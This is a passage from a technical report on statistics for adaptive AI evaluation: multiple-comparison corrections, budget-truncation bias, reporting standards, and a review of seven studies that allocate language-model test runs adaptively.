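The *Bonferroni* correction divides the accepted error by the number of comparisons. For four comparisons, each interval has a 1.25% chance of error and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.50. The correction works however the comparisons are correlated. *Dunnett's method* accounts for the shared baseline and gives a multiplier of 2.44 when SDs and run numbers are equal. Unequal allocation changes the correlations, so the team has to calculate the Dunnett multiplier for its own design.

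In the example, the ordinary interval for C's advantage over A ran from $1 to $11 under equal allocation. The Bonferroni correction widens it to −$0.37 to $12.37, so the team can no longer conclude that C is better than A. Under the plan that makes the widest interval as narrow as possible, the corrected interval runs from about $0.10 to $11.90 and just excludes zero. Pairing narrows the interval much more. With shared tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the corrected interval runs from $1.33 to $10.67.

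Correcting for four comparisons widens the confidence sequence above by only about 10% at 200 runs, compared with 27% for ordinary intervals. A team already using confidence sequences therefore has little reason to skip the correction.

The team should correct its intervals for multiple comparisons if it wants to say that all four are right, or if it will highlight whichever change looks best. If each comparison answers a separate question and the team reports all of them, uncorrected intervals are reasonable as long as it labels them as such.

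### Budgets in tokens or money

If the budget is set in tokens or money, it may run out before some runs finish. Those runs are disproportionately long, so leaving them out biases the average whenever long runs have different results from short ones.

Suppose that 80% of E's runs are short, use one unit of budget and earn $53 on average. The other 20% are long, use nine units and earn $103 on average. E's true mean is $63. The team starts 200 runs in parallel and uses up its budget when all 160 short runs but only 20 of the 40 long ones have finished. The finished runs average $58.56, so E appears to be worth less than A, although E's true mean is $3 higher.

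The error is much smaller if the team makes its runs one at a time, because then it loses at most one run. Long runs use 69% of the budget, so the interrupted run is long 69% of the time and would have earned about $88 on average. Dropping that run from a total of about 200 lowers the average by about $0.12.

The team can avoid most of the problem by keeping enough money in reserve to finish every run it starts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo show that a variant's expected total outcome equals its true mean times its expected number of runs, provided the decision to make each run depends only on earlier results. Dropping unfinished runs breaks this condition, because whether a run counts then depends on its own length. A small bias can remain because the number of runs still varies, but it shrinks quickly as runs accumulate.

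Alternatively, the team can set a token limit per run in advance and score each run by what the agent has achieved when it reaches the limit. The test then measures the agent's performance under that limit, which is fair if the agent has the same limit in deployment.

If some runs remain unfinished, the team can calculate the average twice, once with the worst possible outcome filled in for each missing run and once with the best. In the example, if outcomes must lie between −$350 and $150, E's average with 20 runs missing could be anywhere from $17.70 to $67.70. That range is too wide to be useful, so it is much better to pay for the last runs.

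### What a report must state

A reader can judge an adaptive test only if the report gives enough detail to reconstruct how the team divided the runs and why it stopped. It should state:

- which comparisons the team planned before the test, and whether its claims concern particular trained models, a fixed set of tasks or a training method in general
- the pilot size, the allocation rule and any minimum share, including whether the rule used averages or only SDs, and the probabilities if the choice of variant was random
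- the stopping rule, the maximum budget and how often the team looked at the results
- the number of runs each variant started and finished, and what the team did with crashed, capped, repeated and unfinished runs
- the numbers of tasks, repeats per task and training seeds, and which variants shared tasks
- every planned difference, including the disappointing ones, with its interval, the method behind the interval and any correction for multiple comparisons
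- how much of each variant's variance comes from its most extreme run, and the source of any assumed limit on losses or variance
- whether the winner's reported average comes from the runs that selected it or from fresh ones
- the dates of the runs, the model versions and any known changes to the service

The team should also publish the outcome and cost of each run, in the order it collected them, so that others can recalculate the intervals under different assumptions.

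## Results of adaptive allocation on AI evaluations

Researchers have been testing adaptive allocation on language models since at least 2024. The goal is to pick the best variant in four of the seven studies described here, and to estimate scores accurately in the other three. The adaptive rules usually beat equal allocation where the researchers compared the two, sometimes by a wide margin. But none of the studies tests how to divide runs among variants to estimate the differences between them, which is the purchasing team's main problem.

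### Picking the best of many variants

A developer may want the best of more than 100 combinations of model, prompt and settings. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, looked for ways to find it with few runs. They took six complete tables of scores between 0 and 1, each covering 103 to 205 variants and 784 to 1,546 questions, and revealed a score only when the allocation rule selected it. Their simpler rule, UCB-E, gives the next run to the variant with the highest value of

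average score so far + 1/√(runs so far)

The second term, like the safety margin in Carpentier and colleagues' rule, ensures that a variant with an unlucky start still gets runs. Unlike the interval-width rule, UCB-E does not account for differences in spread and gives more runs to variants that are ahead.

Zhou and colleagues compared UCB-E with two forms of equal allocation. One picked variants and questions at random, and the other ran every variant on the same random questions. One table had 153 models' answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the answers. UCB-E reliably picked the best model, or one practically as good, after 8% of the runs in the full table, or about 64 per model on average. Both forms of equal allocation needed 80% to 90% of the runs.

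Savings this large depend on having many clearly inferior variants. If a rule could immediately recognise the best two variants and split all the runs between them, each would get about 77 times as many runs as under equal allocation with 153 variants, but only 2.5 times as many with five. The savings also depend on how much the variants differ in performance. On the easiest table, UCB-E needed just under 5% of the runs to find the best variant reliably. On the hardest, where many prompts for one model performed almost equally well, even the better of Zhou and colleagues' two methods needed more than 20%.

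The second method also predicts the scores it hasn't revealed. It gives each variant and each question a number, and predicts a variant's score on a question by multiplying their two numbers. It fits 64 such models to random subsets of the revealed scores and chooses the questions on which the models' predictions disagree most.

Nearly all of the gain on the AlpacaEval table came from adaptive allocation, since predicting scores without it was one of the baselines that needed 80% to 90% of the runs. Adding predictions to the adaptive rule reduced the runs needed by a further 10% of the full table on the hardest tables, but increased them by 2% to 3% on the easiest. The predictions helped mainly in choosing which questions to ask. When Zhou and colleagues chose the questions at random and used the predictions only to estimate the variants' averages, the method did clearly worse on a hard table.

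### Weighing the cost of more runs

UCB-E treats all runs as equally expensive and needs a budget set in advance. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) proposes GittinsEval, which accounts for differences in cost and suggests when to stop. For each variant, it calculates a *Gittins index*, the score an alternative would need for further testing of that variant to no longer be worth the cost. The index is higher for a variant that looks good, has an uncertain score or is cheap to run. GittinsEval tests the variant with the highest index on a new batch of questions, then updates its index. It stops when the variant with the highest index has answered every question.

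To compare costs with scores, the team must decide how many score points the cost of a run equals. In the main tests with equal prices, it equals 0.0001 points on a scale from 0 to 1, so a hundred more runs are worthwhile only if they are expected to raise the score of the variant finally chosen by more than one percentage point. This applies the economics-of-selection approach described earlier to benchmark scores instead of money.

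GittinsEval often found a variant almost as good as the best after 1% to 2% of the test runs in a full evaluation, and its stopping rule usually ended testing at 1% to 10%. On a table with 122 variants and 1,000 questions, 1% averages about ten questions per variant. Its advantage over UCB-E at small budgets was clearest on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where the variants were 1,500 combinations of model and prompt. Two older search methods sometimes did better on subjects with few questions.

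The main comparison doesn't include equal allocation, so these results don't show how much GittinsEval gains over it. For the stronger of GittinsEval's two versions, Xie and colleagues used the average scores in the test tables, which a real team wouldn't have, to set the initial assumption about how hard each benchmark was. The other version started from the same general assumption on every benchmark and usually did somewhat worse.

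GittinsEval assumes the largest variance possible for a score between 0 and 1, which is 1/4 for a single run, instead of estimating the variance. A misleading pilot therefore can't make a variant look more consistent than it is. The purchasing team could use this approach only if it had a reliable limit on its agent's losses.

*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares equal allocation with a cost-aware method for finding every variant that no other variant beats on both accuracy and speed. The method works like successive rejects, except that each phase ends by accepting or rejecting the variant whose status is clearest. The number of runs in a phase depends on the known token cost of the remaining variants.

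The main test compared 14 variants (seven models, each at two temperatures) on two benchmarks. At the largest budget, the method returned the wrong set of variants 0.4% of the time on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), compared with 2.6% for equal allocation. On PIQA (questions about everyday physics), the figures were 14.8% and 27.0%. At the smallest budgets, equal allocation was competitive because early decisions to accept or reject a variant were unreliable. Taking costs into account made little difference because the variants' token costs were nearly the same. A similar method that ignored costs had error rates of 0.6% on GSM8K and 16.4% on PIQA.

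The largest budget was equivalent to 5,000 runs per variant, but the study had only 800 stored results for each, so it drew the same results repeatedly. A team that cares only about those 800 questions could have run every variant on all of them with 16% of that budget. The error rates are relevant to a team with a much larger pool of similar questions.

Xue and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses among variants while they are in use, and it did much better than equal allocation. That test counted the quality of every answer, including those given while the rule was still comparing variants. The purchasing team's test runs serve no customers, so better answers during testing don't matter to the team.

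### Comparing answers in pairs

The study closest to simulation research is *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It runs two variants on the same task and has a judge choose the better answer, without numerical scores. The method allocates comparisons among pairs of variants to find the variant that beats each of the others more than half the time, and stops when the choice reaches the required level of confidence. Like OCBA, it gives the next comparison to the pair furthest below its estimated target allocation. It also gives every pair a minimum number of comparisons that grows with the square root of the total.

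In a simulation with 16 variants and 120 possible pairs, the method almost always identified the best variant after a few thousand comparisons. With equal allocation, 30,000 comparisons didn't provide enough evidence to stop. In a second simulation, six features of each of 32 variants determined which answers the judge preferred. The method needed about 6,500 comparisons on average, and the other methods needed 15,000 to 23,000. All the methods used the same model of the judge's preferences, so the difference came from how they allocated comparisons. Hu and colleagues used a simpler stopping threshold than the one in their proof, but the method still chose correctly more than 95% of the time at its average stopping point.

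Another experiment compared six variants of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on four simple tasks, with budgets of 60 or 90 comparisons. This experiment is much closer in size to the purchasing team's problem. Six variants form 15 pairs, so equal allocation gives each pair only six of the 90 comparisons, and a win rate estimated from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The adaptive method picked the best variant clearly more often than the other methods did on counting objects, and noticeably more often on unscrambling words. On the two easier tasks it was always right, but other methods were nearly as good. These results are encouraging for small tests, but four simple tasks are too few to show how much a team should expect to gain.

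### A test of the interval-width rule

The most direct evidence about the interval-width rule comes from ratings by AI judges. A judge model can rate the same answer differently each time, and its ratings vary more for some answers than for others. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) estimated the average rating of each of 1,000 answers, aiming to minimize the largest error. They had two judge models rate every answer 30 times on each of four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They then simulated new ratings by drawing one of the 30 at random each time the rule selected an answer.

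The rule begins with about 20 ratings of each answer. It then gives the next rating to the answer with the highest value of

cautious variance estimate / number of ratings

This is the interval-width rule for averages, except that it multiplies each estimated variance by a safety factor that shrinks towards 1 as ratings accumulate.

With 50,000 ratings, adaptive allocation made the largest error 16% to 36% lower than equal allocation did in all eight combinations of judge and quality. This is similar to the purchasing example, where the ideal allocation lowered the largest standard error of an average by 35%. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many ratings as equal allocation. In their results, 50,000 adaptive ratings did at least as well as 100,000 equally divided ones in four of the eight combinations and worse in the other four. Since error is inversely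 proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, equal allocation would need 1.4 to 2.4 times as many ratings to match the adaptive rule at 50,000.

The advantage was smaller with 100,000 ratings, when the largest error was 4% to 29% lower than under equal allocation. With the true variances, the rule still lowered it by 22% to 42%, so the problem was probably in the variance estimates. Starting with 11 ratings per answer instead of 20 made the problem much worse. The largest error then stopped falling, and at 50,000 ratings it was almost the same as under equal allocation.

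The safety factor probably explains this. If an answer's first ratings are all the same, its estimated variance is zero, and multiplying by the safety factor leaves it at zero. The answer then gets no more ratings as long as any other answer has a positive estimate. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 4 nine times out of ten and a 1 otherwise, for a true average of 3.7. The first 11 ratings are all 4s 31% of the time, and the first 20 are all 4s 12% of the time. In those cases the error stays at 0.3 however large the budget is. With 1,000 answers, a few such cases are enough to determine the largest error.

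The purchasing team makes the same mistake when its pilot misses E's rare loss, and it can happen even when every score lies within a narrow range. Carpentier and colleagues avoid it by adding a safety margin to the variance estimate instead of multiplying the estimate.

### When the widest interval doesn't matter

The interval-width rule suits a team that wants accurate averages, but it can waste runs if the team needs to know something else. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how many tasks on a fixed benchmark a system passes reliably, for example more than 90% of the time. They test one system at a time and allocate repeated runs among the tasks. For each task, they calculate the probability that its true pass rate is above the threshold. They then run the task whose result they expect to most reduce the uncertainty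 in the count.

Suppose the system passed one task in 5 of 10 runs and another in 9 of 10, and that all pass rates were equally plausible beforehand. The first task has the wider interval, so the interval-width rule would run it again. But the probability that its true pass rate is above 90% is only about 0.03%, so the team would learn almost nothing from another run about whether it is. For the second task the probability is about 30%, and further runs could easily change it.

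Kher and colleagues compared this rule with equal allocation in 1,000 replays per benchmark. The rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks, GAIA and the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, and more than 50% fewer on a test in which a judge compared two models' answers. Both allocations used the same statistical model for their estimates, so the reduction came from the choice of tasks.

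The rule saved almost no runs on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused nearly all the requests almost every time. Showing that a refusal rate is above 95% takes about 59 runs without a failure, and most requests needed that many, so the rule had few runs to reallocate. With a threshold of 80% or lower, most requests needed only a few runs, and the rule saved 54% to 84% of runs.

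The rule also extends to two systems if both are always run on the same task. In a simulation with half as many runs per system as there were tasks, this picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation. Both systems still got the same number of runs, so the result doesn't show whether the noisier one should get more.

### When equal sampling wins

A team can also choose questions for a new model by looking at how earlier models answered them. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses this approach to estimate one model's average score on a fixed benchmark. It uses a confidence sequence so that the team can stop at any time. The method predicts the chance that the new model will answer each question correctly, and favours questions that should narrow the confidence interval fastest. On the paper's synthetic test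 data, choosing questions with equal probability sometimes worked better than these adaptive rules.

They identify two causes. The predictions can be wrong, and the errors accumulate. Very unequal probabilities also make the estimate unstable, because it has to correct for how often each question is chosen. With *N* questions, each answer contributes

average prediction + (outcome − prediction) / (*N* × probability of choosing the question)

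If every question is equally likely to be drawn, the divisor is 1. If a question has a tenth of that probability, the divisor is 0.1, and its prediction error counts ten times as much. An uneven allocation can therefore produce rare, extreme values even when each outcome is scored only as right or wrong. Hsu and Shekhar try to limit these values by mixing the adaptive rules with equal sampling, much as a minimum share keeps a misleading pilot from leaving a variant with too few runs.

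### How strong the evidence is

The table compares the seven studies.

| Study | Did it beat equal allocation? | Main source of the gain | Replayed stored results? | Bounded outcomes? | Training seeds varied? | Interval coverage checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Allocation, with help from predictions on hard tables | Yes | Yes | No | Selection only |
| Xie and colleagues | Not in the main comparison | Allocation, plus prior information in the stronger version | Yes | Yes | No | Selection only |
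| Xue and colleagues | Yes, except at the smallest budgets | Allocation | Yes | Yes | No | Selection only |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes, with near-ties on easy tasks | Allocation | No, simulated and apparently new answers | Yes | No | Selection only |
| Kher and colleagues | Yes, except on JailbreakBench at a high threshold | Allocation | Yes | Yes | No | In one study of judge scores |
| Saha and colleagues | Yes | Allocation | Yes | Yes | No | No, only errors |
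| Hsu and Shekhar | Not always | Predictions from earlier models and choice of questions | No, synthetic data | Yes | No | Guaranteed by proof |

In the studies that include equal allocation as a comparison, the gains mostly come from allocating runs adaptively. But some gains are probably larger than a new user would get, because the researchers chose settings that worked well on the same data they reported. Zhou and colleagues did this for the exploration term in UCB-E, Saha and colleagues for the length of the first phase, and Xie and colleagues for the price of a run. Xue and colleagues were more careful and chose the settings for their online rule using 200 questions that they kept out of the tests.

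There is much less evidence on intervals. In Kher and colleagues' study of judge scores, 90% intervals contained the true value 98% to 100% of the time, so they were reliable but wider than necessary. A study that replays a complete table could easily check coverage, because the table supplies the true averages. Teams that want to report intervals after an adaptive test still have to rely mainly on the theory and simulations described in the previous section.

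None of the studies repeated a training with different seeds, so their results apply to particular models, prompts and settings, not to training methods.

### Heavy tails, dependence and several variants

Some of these studies involve several variants whose results depend on each other. Hu and colleagues run both variants in a comparison on the same task, and Zhou and colleagues use the similarities between variants to predict scores. Both methods did well, but only with outcomes that can't be extreme. GittinsEval treats the variants as independent, as do Xue and colleagues' methods. Xue and colleagues also drew each variant's stored results separately, so their replays didn't test what happens when variants share tasks.

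None of the seven AI studies uses heavy-tailed outcomes, so none tests heavy tails together with dependence or with several variants. Saha and colleagues remark that their proof could be adapted to heavy-tailed scores, but all the ratings in their experiment were on a bounded scale. Simulations without AI systems, such as Broadie and colleagues' tests of OCBA, have combined heavy tails with several variants, but those tests didn't use shared tasks.

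Xue and colleagues found that counting the actual number of tokens in each answer against the budget, instead of the average, made almost no difference to their results, because the answers were short and the budget was large. In the agent runs described earlier, where 5% of runs used about 83% of the tokens, the same change could exhaust the budget much sooner than planned.

Replaying stored results also limits what researchers can learn about rare losses. A loss that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of being absent from 30 stored results. If it is absent, it cannot appear in any replay, so researchers cannot distinguish an allocation rule that would find the loss in practice from one that would miss it.

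The purchasing team could run the missing test as a simulation, without any agent runs. It would generate outcomes for all five variants on the same tasks, give E its rare loss of $389, and make some of the other variants fail on the same confusing listings. Over thousands of simulated experiments, it could then count how often the intervals contained the true differences under equal allocation, the interval-width rule and a plan with a minimum share. The result would depend on how often the team assumed that different variants fail on the same task, so it should try several values.
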